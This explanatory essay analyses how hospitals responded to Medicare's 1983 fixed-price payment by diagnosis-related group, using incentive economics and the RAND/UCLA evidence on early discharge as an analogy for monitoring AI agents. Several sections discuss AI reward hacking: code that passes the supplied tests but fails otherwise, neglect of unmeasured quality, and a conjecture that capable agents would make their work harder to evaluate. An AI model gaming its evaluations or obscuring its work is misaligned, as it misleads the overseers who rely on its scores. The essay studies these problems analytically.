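# How hospitals responded to fixed-price payment, and what it teaches about monitoring AI agents

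## How does a fixed price per hospital stay work, and what does the payer see?

Medicare is the US federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over, many disabled people, and patients with permanent kidney failure. Until 1983, it reimbursed each hospital for the cost of its patients' care. On October 1 of that year, it began paying most hospitals a price per stay, fixed in advance and based on the patient's diagnosis and treatment. Under this prospective payment system (PPS), an extra test or day in bed usually added to a hospital's costs without raising its payment, whereas before it had brought in more money.

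Traditional Medicare still generally sets its hospital rates in advance, according to *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2026), a chapter in the yearly report of MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Slides for the commission by Binkowski, Fout and colleagues (2026) report 6.5 million stays in 3,095 hospitals in 2024, at a total of $104.6 billion.

A hospital on a fixed price is an *optimizer*, meaning any person, firm or AI system that adjusts its conduct to do better on the measure that rewards it. Medicare wanted good care, but it paid on a short list of recorded facts that left out much of what makes care good. An *unmeasured dimension* is an aspect of quality that matters to the payer but does not affect the reward. AI developers face a similar gap whenever they train or test a system against a score. The system may score well without doing what they wanted,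 for example by producing code that passes the supplied tests and fails on everything else, which developers call *reward hacking*. The comparison with hospitals could turn out to be loose, but hospitals keep charts, so experts can check years later what happened.

### Paying for costs, and why Congress stopped

Under the old method, a hospital received interim payments during the year, filed a cost report at year's end, and settled with Medicare over which costs were allowable. In the program's early years, Medicare also added a 2 percent bonus. Mayes (2006), in *The Origins, Development, and Passage of Medicare’s Revolutionary Prospective Payment System*, points out that because the bonus was a percentage of cost, every increase in cost earned the hospital a little extra. A hospital that saved $100 lost $102 in revenue. The head of the for-profit hospitals' lobby told Mayes about a chief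 executive who planned to sell his company the day the new law passed, because under the old one "you could be an idiot and make a fortune on Medicare reimbursement."

Between 1966 and 1976, consumer prices rose 89 percent and hospital costs rose 345 percent. Medicare's own hospital costs rose from $3 billion in 1967 to $37 billion in 1983, according to *Medicare Hospital Prospective Payment System* (2001), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS runs Medicare, and the Inspector General is its internal auditor. Not all of the increase was waste, because enrollment grew and some of the money bought new treatments that saved lives.

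Congress had tried milder remedies. In 1972 it authorized limits on "routine" hospital costs, such as room and board, but not on "ancillary" costs, which were related to how sick a patient was. Hospitals then reclassified some routine costs as ancillary. Stuart Altman, who had advised President Nixon on health policy, told Mayes that they would turn nurses into "respiratory nurses", whose wages Medicare then reimbursed in full as an ancillary cost. President Carter twice proposed a general cap on hospital spending, but Congress didn't pass it either time. Hospitals promised to restrain their costs voluntarily instead, which worked for about a year, but in 1981 their costs rose by more than 17 percent.

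A shortage of cash in Social Security finally forced the change. The recession of the early 1980s cut payroll tax receipts, and the government borrowed from Medicare's hospital fund to keep paying pensions. The date when the hospital fund was expected to run out moved up to 1988. In 1982 Congress tightly limited what Medicare would pay and asked HHS for a prospective plan by the end of the year. Hospitals disliked the limits so much that they were ready to accept almost any replacement. Congress then attached the plan to the bill that rescued Social Security, which passed in March 1983 with very little debate about hospitals. By Mayes's account, most members of Congress did not understand how the new payment worked.

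### A tool for reviewing care becomes a price list

A payer that sets a fixed price per stay has to decide which stays to treat as the same. The method for doing this came from Yale researchers who had been working on a different problem. John Thompson, a former nurse who taught hospital administration, wanted to know why the cost of care varied by up to a factor of two among Connecticut's 35 hospitals, even though none was run for profit and all hired from roughly the same labor market. He took the question to Robert Fetter, a professor of management, who asked him what the hospitals' products were. Thompson said that they treated patients. As a colleague remembered it, Fetter replied that Ford makes cars, but a Pinto is not a Lincoln, meaning that treating patients was too broad a category to count as one product.

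So they set out to define the products. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study* (1988), the team worked through more than a third of a million hospital records, noting each patient's age, complicating illnesses, treatment and length of stay. They used statistics to find groups of patients with similar lengths of stay, a proxy for the resources each patient used, and physicians judged whether each group made clinical sense. The resulting diagnosis-related groups, or DRGs, are categories of hospital stays with similar expected cost. *Case mix definition by diagnosis-related groups*, by Fetter, Shin and colleagues, presented 383 of them, and by 1983 there were 468.

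Thompson and Fetter invented diagnosis-related groups (DRGs) to help hospital managers see whether some physicians kept patients too long or ordered too many X-rays, and to review quality, not to set prices. They toured the country with the idea, but hardly anyone adopted it. Quinn (2014) also describes DRGs as originally a management tool, and *Diagnosis Related Groups* (Fetter, 1991) still listed quality control among their uses, along with budgeting and cost control. New Jersey was the first to pay hospitals by DRG, starting in 1980, after a health officer from New Haven who knew the Yale work became the state's health commissioner.

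The HHS task force on the new system preferred a simpler flat rate per discharge, with DRGs used only to set an overall cost limit for each hospital. Richard Schweiker, the secretary of HHS, overruled it because a flat rate would have encouraged hospitals to select healthier patients. That is a good reason to let the price depend on the diagnosis, but the payer then relies on the hospital to report the diagnosis.

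In 1988, the HHS Office of Inspector General recognized that Medicare was paying bills with two systems built for other purposes. Statisticians had built the coding system for research, and Fetter and Thompson had built the set of groups for reviewing care. Clerks' choices between plausible codes had made little difference before, but now they affected $27 billion a year in payments.

### From the bedside to the price

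The claim begins when the patient leaves the hospital, or dies there. In the 1980s it went through these steps:

1. The attending physician writes down the principal diagnosis, any secondary diagnoses and any procedures, and signs a statement that they are correct. The principal diagnosis is the condition that, after study, proved chiefly responsible for the admission. It need not be the most serious thing wrong with the patient.
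2. The hospital's coders translate these words into numbers from a standard classification with codes for about 10,000 diseases and 1,080 types of procedure. The claim has room for five diagnoses and three procedures.
3. A private company under contract to Medicare runs the claim through a program that checks for invalid codes and incoherent data. Claims that fail go back to the hospital.
4. A second program, GROUPER, assigns the DRG. It sorts the stay by principal diagnosis into one of 23 broad categories, mostly body systems, then divides it further by surgery, age, complications and the patient's status at discharge.
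5. A third program, PRICER, adjusts for local wages and other features of the hospital and produces the payment.

GROUPER uses the codes and a few facts about the patient, and nothing else from the medical chart. Latta and Helbing give an example of how mechanical the sorting is in *Medicare short-stay hospital services by diagnosis-related groups*. If a patient's principal diagnosis is heart failure but surgeons remove the gallbladder, GROUPER assigns the stay to DRG 468, a group for operations unrelated to the principal diagnosis, instead of the heart category.

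Each DRG has a *relative weight*, a number that expresses how costly it is compared with the average stay. A stay with a weight of 2.0 should cost about twice the average. Medicare's administrators took the first weights from a 20 percent sample of 1981 cases. Leaving aside unusually expensive patients, the payment is

payment = standardized amount × relative weight × (1 + hospital adjustments)

The standardized amount is the price of a stay with a weight of 1. The adjustments cover, for example, the extra costs of teaching hospitals and of hospitals that treat many poor patients.

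In 1985 the standardized amount averaged $2,972 in urban areas. In the 1983 list, the HHS Office of Inspector General notes, a heart-valve operation with cardiac catheterization had a weight of 6.8527, and aftercare for cancer a weight of 0.2071. Without adjustments:

- Heart-valve operation: $2,972 × 6.8527 = $20,366
- Cancer aftercare: $2,972 × 0.2071 = $616

This calculation mixes figures from two years and is only an illustration. With the 1985 weights in Latta and Helbing's table, the results are $20,155 and $609. The calculation also differs from what hospitals were actually paid, because Congress phased the system in, and in 1985 half of each hospital's rate was still based on its own past costs.

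A hospital's *case-mix index* is the average weight of all its stays, and it measures how sick the patients appear on paper. The national figure for 1984 was 1.1389. A hospital with that index and the urban amount would have collected about $3,385 per stay before adjustments, and a rise of 0.1 in the index would have added $297 per stay. The index rises when sicker patients arrive, when simple cases move to outpatient clinics, or when coders describe the same patients in costlier terms, which is *upcoding* if the medical record does not support it. Most lens operations seem to have moved to outpatient clinics, as Medicare stays for them fell from 438,675 in 1983 to 26,655 in 1988. MedPAC's *Hospital acute inpatient services payment system* (2025) describes the same core adjustment, in which a base rate is multiplied up or down for the case mix of each stay.

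### Who keeps the difference

The hospital keeps any of the fixed payment it does not spend, and bears the loss if it spends more. In its 2001 paper, the HHS Office of Inspector General illustrated this with Sara, an invented 72-year-old widow who breaks her thigh bone falling off her porch in San Francisco. The base rate, adjusted for the city's high wages, is $5,128.92. Multiplying it by her DRG's weight of 1.8128 gives $9,297.71, and supplements for teaching and for treating poor patients raise the payment to $11,303.23. She stays five days and her care costs $9,983.64, so the hospital keeps about $1,320.

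If she had needed a few more days, the hospital could easily have lost that surplus, because Medicare would have paid nothing toward them. The hospital could have asked for an extra *outlier* payment only if the cost had exceeded the payment by $14,050. Until a stay reaches that threshold, the hospital pays for every additional day itself. The 1983 law set aside 5 to 6 percent of hospital payments for outliers, which are stays of extraordinary length or cost.

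Sara also has diabetes, which matters because a second illness on the claim can move a patient into a better-paid group. In the 1988 list that Latta and Helbing reproduce, an operation on the hip or femur had a weight of 2.1776 with a complication or accompanying illness, 35 percent more than the 1.6104 without one.

The price can still be fair on average. Medicare set it from average costs and expected hospitals to lose money on some patients and make money on others. But Medicare pays the same price for two patients in the same DRG even when one needs much more care. Physicians decide when a patient goes home, and they bill Medicare separately from the hospital.

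### What is on the claim

In 1985 Congress's research office for technology went through the available data to find out how anyone might tell whether PPS was harming patients. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Medicare's Prospective Payment System* (1985) lists the contents of Medicare's record of a hospital stay:

- the patient's identification number, age, sex and state of residence
- the hospital, and the dates of admission and discharge
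- up to five diagnoses and three procedures
- days in intensive or coronary care
- total charges by department, such as radiology or physical therapy
- whether the patient left alive, and where to: home, a nursing home, or home with nursing visits

The payer can use the claim to count days in hospital, and it could soon see that stays were getting shorter, but it cannot tell whether a patient was ready to leave. Suppose two women have the same broken hip, the same operation and the same six days in hospital, and both are discharged to a nursing home. One can stand and is thinking clearly, while the other has had a fever since the morning and does not know where she is. Leaving hospital with an unresolved clinical problem, as the second woman does, is called *instability at discharge*. Their claims and payments can be identical. The claim also doesn't record pain, whether the patient can dress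 herself, or what her daughter will have to give up to look after her.

Death is a special case because Medicare could see which patients died, in the hospital or afterward, by matching the dates of death in its enrollment file to hospital stays. Where death entered the price, it was used to predict cost, not to penalize bad care. Latta and Helbing's table has separate groups for heart-attack patients who left the hospital alive and those who died. The group for deaths had a lower weight than the group for uncomplicated survivals in 1983 (1.1360 against 1.3651), but a higher one by 1988 (1.3979 against 1.2002).

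Much of what is missing from the claim is in the medical chart, where staff record examinations, test results and their observations of the patient. Under PPS, physician-run review organizations checked some of these charts. But even a good chart covers only the hospital stay. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that it omits later outpatient care, the time to full recovery and the patient's satisfaction, and thought that measuring physical function, emotional well-being and the effects on family members would require surveying patients. Charts cost more to use than claims, and surveys cost more still. The payer already receives claims with the bills, while extracting data from charts could cost as much as $40 a case, or $120,000 for a study of 1,000 patients in each of three conditions.

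## Why would a hospital or an AI agent neglect what is not measured?

Care that doesn't appear on the claim still uses nurses' time and hospital beds, so a hospital paid a fixed price saves money by providing less of it. Economists treat this as a problem between a *principal*, who wants something done, and an *agent*, who does it but has different interests. Here the principal is Medicare or an AI developer, and the agent is a hospital or an AI system.

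### Paying for one task out of several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard model of an agent with several tasks. They start from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. (One teacher in South Carolina simply gave her classes the answers.)

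In the model, the agent divides effort among tasks. The principal benefits from all of them but sees only noisy signals of some, and pays the agent a fixed sum plus a commission based on those signals. The agent puts effort into each task until the burden of doing more would outweigh the extra commission, and effort on a task without a signal earns no commission.

How badly the unmeasured task suffers depends on how the tasks interact. They are *substitutes* if effort on one makes effort on the other more costly, and *complements* if it makes it less costly. When the signal has no noise, the best commission on the measured task is

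commission = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises with effort on it. Suppose extra effort on either task is worth $10. If the tasks don't interact, the commission should be $10. If they are substitutes and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, it should be $5, because some of the extra effort on the measured task comes from the unmeasured one. If they are complements and the ratio is −0.5, it should be $15.

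When only part of a job can be measured, it is sometimes best to pay no bonus for that part. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a homeowner who can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the work is careful, and for whom a careless job is worthless. If the contractor is equally willing to spend his hours on speed or care, even a small bonus for punctuality will lead him to spend them all on speed. The homeowner does better to pay a fixed wage. This result assumes the contractor will do a fair amount of work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for most nurses and physicians.

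A fixed price per stay may sound like a fixed wage, but it amounts to a 100 percent commission on saving money.

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that pay an agent based on something other than the principal's objective. These contracts generally fail to produce the best effort, even from an agent who doesn't mind risk, and how well they work depends on how the measure relates to the objective. For hospitals, that relationship varies from patient to patient. Two women may have identical claims for a broken hip when only one is ready to go home. The physician can often tell which one, but discharging either saves the hospital about the same amount.

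### The physician between patient and hospital

Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, had already modeled this physician three years into PPS. In their model, the physician chooses how much hospital care to order, the patient accepts it, and the physician cares about both the patient's benefit and the hospital's profit. The weight α is the value the physician places on a dollar of patient benefit relative to a dollar of profit. Let b be the benefit of one more unit of care and c its cost.

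- If Medicare reimburses the cost, more care leaves the hospital's profit unchanged, and the physician goes on until b = 0.
- If Medicare pays a fixed price, more care reduces profit, and the physician stops when αb = c.

Care is efficient at b = c, where the last unit is worth exactly what it costs. Cost reimbursement leads to more care than this. A fixed price leads to the efficient amount only if α = 1, meaning that the physician values a dollar of benefit to the patient as much as a dollar to the hospital. In an invented example where a day in hospital costs $500 and α is one half, the physician will discharge the patient once another day is worth less than $1,000 to the patient. The patient would therefore miss a day worth $700, even though it is worth more than it costs.

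Ellis and McGuire thought that α most likely lay between 0 and 1, because hospitals were powerful and there were too many physicians. They proposed paying hospitals a smaller fixed price plus a share of actual costs. The best share is 1 − α. In the example, Medicare would pay back half of the $500, the hospital would bear the other $250, and the physician would stop when half of the patient's benefit equaled $250, which is the efficient point. A mixed payment would also weaken the incentives to admit patients who need little care, turn away costly ones, and reclassify patients into better-paid groups. Medicare's outlier payments already worked a little like this, but only for extreme stays.

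Nobody knows the value of α. Ellis and McGuire proposed estimating it by comparing how much providers cut care when they bear its cost with how much well-informed patients would cut it if they paid themselves. If providers cut more, α is below 1. They admitted that there was little evidence on how providers respond.

### Why other hospitals may not help

Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, gave the main theoretical case for a price like Medicare's. In this scheme, the regulator pays each firm according to the costs of similar firms. A firm's own savings don't lower its price, so every firm cuts its costs to the efficient level. Shleifer pointed out that Medicare's payment by DRG was very similar to this scheme.

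Basing a hospital's price on other hospitals' costs works well if those costs fall because hospitals cut waste. It works less well if hospitals also save by leaving out care that nobody measures, because both kinds of saving lower the price. Ellis and McGuire expected Medicare to reduce its prices roughly in line with hospitals' cost reductions. A hospital that kept providing the unmeasured care would then receive a price based on the costs of hospitals that did not.

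If patients could judge quality before admission, they could avoid bad hospitals. A 1998 paper by Martin Chalkley and James Malcomson considers the case where they can't. When demand doesn't respond to quality, a hospital can skimp without losing patients, and the payer faces a sharper trade-off between quality and cost. Ellis and McGuire suspected that competition could make the problem worse. They thought hospitals competed mainly for physicians, and under a fixed price they wanted physicians who ordered little. Even a good reputation could hurt a hospital, since it might attract the sickest and costliest patients in each DRG.

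I would not lean on that last argument too heavily.

The usual theory is that hospitals compete on quality when a regulated price exceeds the cost of treating one more patient, and most studies of Medicare patients have found better quality in more competitive markets. But a hospital can compete only on the kinds of quality that patients or their physicians notice.

### From contracts to reward functions

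*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this economics to AI. A contract is incomplete when it doesn't specify what the agent should do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, drafting is costly, and a court can't verify some of what matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a *reward function*, the rule that scores an AI system's behavior in training, is incomplete for much the same reasons. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for speed, but can hardly reward it for making room for other drivers. It may then be better to reward speed less strongly than the developer could, which is Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice.

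They also describe a difference between people and machines. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and someone later puts a vase in her path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she would be ashamed to break it or might lose her job. Law and custom guide her where the contract doesn't. A robot with the same terms as its reward function knocks the vase over. Law and custom also constrain hospitals in many ways, including through professional ethics and malpractice suits, and Ellis and McGuire expected these constraints to limit the worst neglect.

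In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward depends on only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. They prove that if the robot's optimization converges, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, so it would not have finished optimizing.

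Driving an unrewarded attribute to its minimum need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the reward must be able to fall very low. The paper's example is a system that recommends content and is rewarded for advertising revenue and engagement, but not for diversity or the community's well-being. Total value rises at first, then falls as the system keeps reducing diversity and well-being.

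The same model suggests two remedies. The designer can forbid the robot to change the attributes missing from the reward, which is hard when nobody has a list of them. The designer can also keep revising the reward toward whatever now matters most, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) from NeurIPS, the AI conference that accepted the paper, raised a concern about how far the results apply to real settings. The hospital case gives that concern some support, because a physician with any regard for patients stops cutting care well before it reaches the minimum.

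### The distortion index

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for such regard. Their agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide among dimensions of quality. The principal gives dimension i a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each dimension that it covers a reward weight rᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1, the *alignment gap*, expresses how far the score drives the agent's behavior, as opposed to the principal's own aims. The agent behaves as if its weights were

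- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured dimension

The *distortion index* is this effective weight divided by the true weight wᵢ. Wang and Huang point out that developers can often compute the reward weights directly from the scoring model, which no one can do with a hospital's motives. The term 1 − λ has much the same role as Ellis and McGuire's α.

Take a coding agent with two equally valuable dimensions, so both true weights are 1. The measured one is how many tests the code passes, and the unmeasured one is how easily another programmer can maintain it. The evaluation rewards only the tests, with weight 1, and the alignment gap is 0.5. The effective weights, which here equal the indices, are then

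- tests: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1
- maintainability: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Suppose the quality of each dimension is the square root of the effort e put into it, and total effort is 1. The agent maximizes √e₁ + 0.5√e₂. At the maximum, a little more effort would add the same amount to either term, so √e₁ = 2√e₂ and e₁ is four times e₂. The agent therefore splits its effort 80/20, whereas the principal would have chosen 50/50.

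| | Principal's choice | Agent's choice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests (measured) | 0.707 | 0.894 | +26% |
| Maintainability (unmeasured) | 0.707 | 0.447 | −37% |
| Total value | 1.414 | 1.342 | −5% |

The score rises by a quarter while maintainability falls by more than a third. Total value drops by only 5 percent, so even someone who could observe it could easily miss the drop or blame it on something else. An overall measure such as average patient outcome could hide a loss in the same way.

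Wang and Huang state in a corollary that a measured dimension receives too little effort if its index is below 1, but this fails in our example. If the reward weight on tests is lowered to 0.9, the index for tests falls to 0.95, yet tests still get 78 percent of the effort instead of the ideal 50. Whether a dimension gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others, not with 1.

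A more serious gap, for anyone deciding what to monitor, is that the index is 1 − λ for every unmeasured dimension, so it can't rank them. Which one an agent neglects first depends partly on how much each extra minute of effort achieves. If the first few minutes achieve most of what can be achieved, the agent can trim the later minutes with little loss, but if every minute achieves about as much as the last, it gains more by cutting deeply. It also depends on what the agent cares about, since a nurse may tolerate a patient's boredom but not the patient's pain. A single λ can't represent that difference, so we have to use patients' records to learn the order in which parts of hospital care declined.

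### Is the neglect inevitable?

Wang and Huang call reward hacking a "structural inevitability" and derive it from axioms they think no alignment researcher could deny. The main result uses four: quality has several dimensions, the evaluation measures only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and its resources are finite. These axioms are mild, but the proof also relies on assumptions beyond them.

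Wang and Huang's distortion theorem requires an alignment gap above zero, which they list as a separate condition. Their third axiom doesn't guarantee this gap, because an evaluation might change an agent's behavior during training by instilling the principal's own aims. The theorem also requires dimensions with a reward weight of exactly zero, and a limited evaluation doesn't necessarily have any. For example, an expert could read a whole medical chart and give it one grade. Wang and Huang answer that a single score is only one dimension of feedback and so loses the most information. But in their own model, a single score that adds up all the dimensions with the right weights leads the agent to the ideal split of effort, even if the agent doesn't know how it did on each dimension. The grade just has to drop when any dimension gets worse. In practice, an expert's grade will miss some things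 and misjudge others, so some distortion is very likely, but it doesn't follow from undeniable axioms alone.

Their other main claim concerns AI agents with tools, such as a web browser or a database. The fifth axiom is that each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does some fraction of the pairs of tools, because the agent can misuse one tool's output in another. If every pair counts, 10 tools add at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools at least 5,050. If the evaluation budget grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers approaches zero. This part of the argument holds, given the axiom.

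Wang and Huang's conclusion that distortion therefore grows without bound does not follow. If the evaluation covers nothing, every effective weight is (1 − λ)wᵢ, so the weights are in the right proportions and the agent divides its effort ideally, as under the fixed wage. How distortion changes as coverage falls toward zero depends on how strongly the evaluation rewards the dimensions it still covers. The next table extends the worked example to many equally valuable dimensions, of which the evaluation covers three per tool.

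| Tools | Dimensions | Share covered | Loss of value if each covered dimension has reward weight 1 | Loss of value if the reward weights always add up to the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 55% | 5% | 9% |
| 20 | 210 | 29% | 6% | 22% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 6% | 2% | 55% |

If the reward on each covered dimension stays the same, the loss peaks at about 6 percent and then shrinks, because the few measured dimensions can draw only a limited amount of effort away from thousands of others. If the developer concentrates the same total reward on a shrinking share of the dimensions, the loss grows much as Wang and Huang fear. Low coverage is therefore most dangerous when a lot of reward depends on the score. A payer or developer who can't measure more can still lower the reward for what is measured.

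Another remedy is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that a principal should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) proved a related result for copies of one AI model. A designer whose rewards depend only on coarse features may be unable to get a certain output from any single copy, but can sometimes get it by giving the copies different rewards and combining their outputs. Medicare partly divided the work this way by paying physicians separately from hospitals, but Ellis and McGuire worried that hospitals would influence the physicians anyway.

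All of this assumes that the agent does not manipulate the measure. The South Carolina teacher did, and a hospital can too, because it writes the diagnoses that set its price. Ellis and McGuire treated pure reclassification as moving money from the payer to the hospital without affecting treatment. Wang and Huang conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable AI agent would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate. Measuring more dimensions would then help less, because the agent could undo some of the gain.

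### When the measured effort also helps the rest

The worked example assumes that effort spent on passing tests does nothing for maintainability. Suppose instead that a quarter of that effort also makes the code easier to maintain, as it might if the agent has to tidy the code to find bugs. The agent then puts all its effort into the tests, but maintainability ends up only 24 percent below the principal's ideal, compared with 37 percent before, and total value is less than 2 percent below its ideal. Wang and Huang accept that such spillovers reduce the distortion, but expect some distortion to remain as long as the overlap is imperfect. If the tasks are strong complements, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula implies that the principal should reward the measured task more, which is the reverse of the usual advice.

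Hospital care contains both kinds of relationship. If a patient catches an infection on her second day, the hospital has to pay for more drugs and more days in bed out of its fixed price. Preventing the infection saves the hospital money and spares the patient, so a fixed price should encourage prevention. The incentive is much weaker for an infection that appears only after she goes home, because the payment for her stay does not have to cover the treatment. If the models are right, care should have suffered most where the harm came after discharge.

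## Were Medicare patients sent home too early, and did it harm them?

In 1985, researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) began measuring the harm from early discharge by reading medical charts from before and after 1983 and tracing what became of the patients. They found that more patients left the hospital with unresolved problems, and that mortality did not rise. The first finding is solid, but the mortality finding is weaker than it sounds because the number of deaths that early discharge could plausibly have caused was too small for the study to detect.

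### What RAND and UCLA compared

*The Effects of the DRG-based Prospective Payment System on Quality of Care* (Kahn, Rubenstein and colleagues, 1990) describes a four-year evaluation with three aims: to compare patients' outcomes after allowing for how sick they were at admission, to judge their care in the hospital, and to record their condition when they left. The evaluation took clinical details from patients' charts and used Medicare's files to find out what happened to them after they left.

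The patients came from about 300 hospitals in California, Florida, Indiana, Pennsylvania and Texas. Half were hospitalized in 1981 or 1982, and half in 1985 or 1986. Each had one of five conditions: congestive heart failure, a heart attack, pneumonia, a stroke or a hip fracture. The team chose these conditions because they are severe and often fatal, according to RAND's own summary of the project, *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006). This choice makes a change in mortality easier to detect, but it excludes most other reasons older people go into the hospital, such as planned surgery.

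The sample in the paper on outcomes has 14,012 patients, while the one in RAND's summary has 16,758. The other 2,746 were most likely people hospitalized for depression, a sixth group that the team analyzed separately.

Allowing for sickness at admission matters because PPS may have changed which patients were admitted. If mild cases moved to outpatient clinics, the remaining patients would be sicker on average and more of them would die, even if care was as good as before. But claims are a poor measure of sickness because hospitals may have upcoded. If equally sick patients looked sicker in the 1985 claims than in the 1981 claims, adjusting for sickness with claims would overstate the expected deaths in 1985 and make the later care look better than it was. The team therefore measured sickness from the clinical details in the charts.

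These are some of the results for the five conditions together:

| | 1981–82 | 1985–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Died in the hospital | 16.1% | 12.6% |
| Died within 180 days of admission, adjusted for sickness | 29.6% | 29.0% |
| Received poor or very poor care, in physicians' judgment | 25% | 12% |
| Left too soon and in unstable condition, in physicians' judgment | 4% | 7% |

The two mortality figures come from Kahn, Keeler and colleagues (1990), in *Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-based Prospective Payment System*. They also found that the average stay fell by 24 percent and that adjusted mortality within 30 days of admission fell by 1.1 percentage points. (The fall in stays is for ordinary short-stay hospitals, and Newhouse and Byrne (1988), in *Did Medicare's Prospective Payment System Cause Length of Stay to Fall*, found signs that some very long-stay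 patients had moved to hospitals exempt from PPS.)

The physicians' judgments come from *Changes in quality of care for five diseases measured by implicit review* (1990), for which physicians read 1,366 of the charts. In an *implicit* review, the reader gives an overall opinion of the care instead of checking it against fixed criteria. Such opinions can be unreliable, but these had some connection with survival. Among patients whose care the reviewers rated very poor, 30 percent died within 30 days of admission, compared with 17 percent of those whose care they rated very good.

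### Why fewer patients died in the hospital

The fall in hospital deaths from 16.1 to 12.6 percent is little evidence that fewer patients died. It counts only deaths before discharge, so hospitals that send patients home sooner have fewer days in which a death can be counted. A patient who would have died in the ward on day 12 may now die that same day in a nursing home.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose every patient faces the same small risk of dying each day, whether in the hospital or not, and 16.1 percent die during a stay of the old length. If hospitals shorten every stay by 24 percent and nothing else changes, the share who die in the hospital becomes

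1 − 0.839^0.76 = 12.5%

That is almost exactly the figure for 1985–86, even though the calculation assumes that no patient lived any longer. The match is partly luck. The risk of dying is usually highest soon after admission, so cutting days from the end of a stay would remove fewer deaths in hospital than the calculation implies. Some of the fall was probably real, since adjusted 30-day mortality also fell, but by 1.1 points rather than 3.5.

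Counting only deaths after discharge misleads in the opposite direction. Subtracting hospital deaths from all deaths within 180 days leaves 13.5 per 100 patients in the earlier period and 16.4 in the later one. These figures are approximate because only the 180-day figures are adjusted for sickness. The increase looks alarming, but the total death rate within 180 days was about the same in both periods.

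The two counts can still move in opposite directions. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization* (2018) looked at Medicare patients with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia during a later program that penalized hospitals for readmissions. Hospital deaths fell for all three conditions, while deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose for heart failure and pneumonia. The rise had begun years before the program, so the penalties don't explain it.

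The remedy is to count deaths over a fixed period from admission, because the hospital can't change when that period ends. The length of the period still matters. Mortality at 30 days was 1.1 percentage points lower under PPS than before it, but at 180 days it was only 0.6 points lower, which Kahn and colleagues treat as essentially no change. The averages are compatible with two explanations for the narrower gap. Better early care may have kept some very frail people alive for a few more weeks, or a few more patients may have died after leaving too soon.

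### The patients who left unstable

Draper and colleagues report that unstable discharges rose by 3 percentage points, or 22 percent, which implies an increase from about one patient in seven to one in six. The number of unstable patients sent home, rather than to a nursing home or another institution, rose by 43 percent. *Characterizing pre-discharge interventions to reduce length of stay for older adults* (Garcia and Hass, 2025) cites the underlying percentages as 10 before PPS and 15 after. Those figures would make the increase 50 percent, but the difference is probably due to rounding. The paper also traces the phrase "quicker and sicker" to this period, when it became the usual description of how patients left the hospital.

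A patient can leave the hospital in unstable condition without leaving too early. The physicians who read the charts thought that 7 percent of patients in the later period had left both too soon and unstable, less than half the share that the study itself counted as unstable. Evidently they considered many of the unstable discharges acceptable. A stroke patient who has become incontinent, for example, may stay incontinent however long she is in the hospital, and a good nursing home may suit her better. But the reviewers' figure also rose by 3 percentage points, so patients with lasting problems recovering elsewhere don't fully explain the increase.

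Of the patients who left unstable, 16 percent died within 90 days, compared with 10 percent of those who left stable. This gap, often the most quoted evidence of harm, may overstate the effect of early discharge. A patient with a new fever or confusion is probably sicker than one without, and would be more likely to die in the next three months even if the hospital kept her. Measuring the effect of the discharge itself would require comparing unstable patients who left with equally unstable patients who stayed.

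But suppose the whole gap was due to leaving too early. PPS added about 3 unstable patients per 100 discharges, and each of them would have had a 6-point higher risk of death:

0.03 × 0.06 = 0.0018

That is 18 additional deaths per 10,000 discharges, or 1,800 per million. The outcomes paper had about 7,000 patients in each period. With mortality near 29 percent, chance alone could easily move the difference between two groups of that size by 1.5 percentage points in either direction, about eight times the size of this effect. So the study was too small to detect such an increase if it occurred.

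The true number is probably lower, for the reason just given, and may be close to zero. Even so, the study supports only the claim that mortality did not rise, which is much weaker than the claim that early discharge killed no one.

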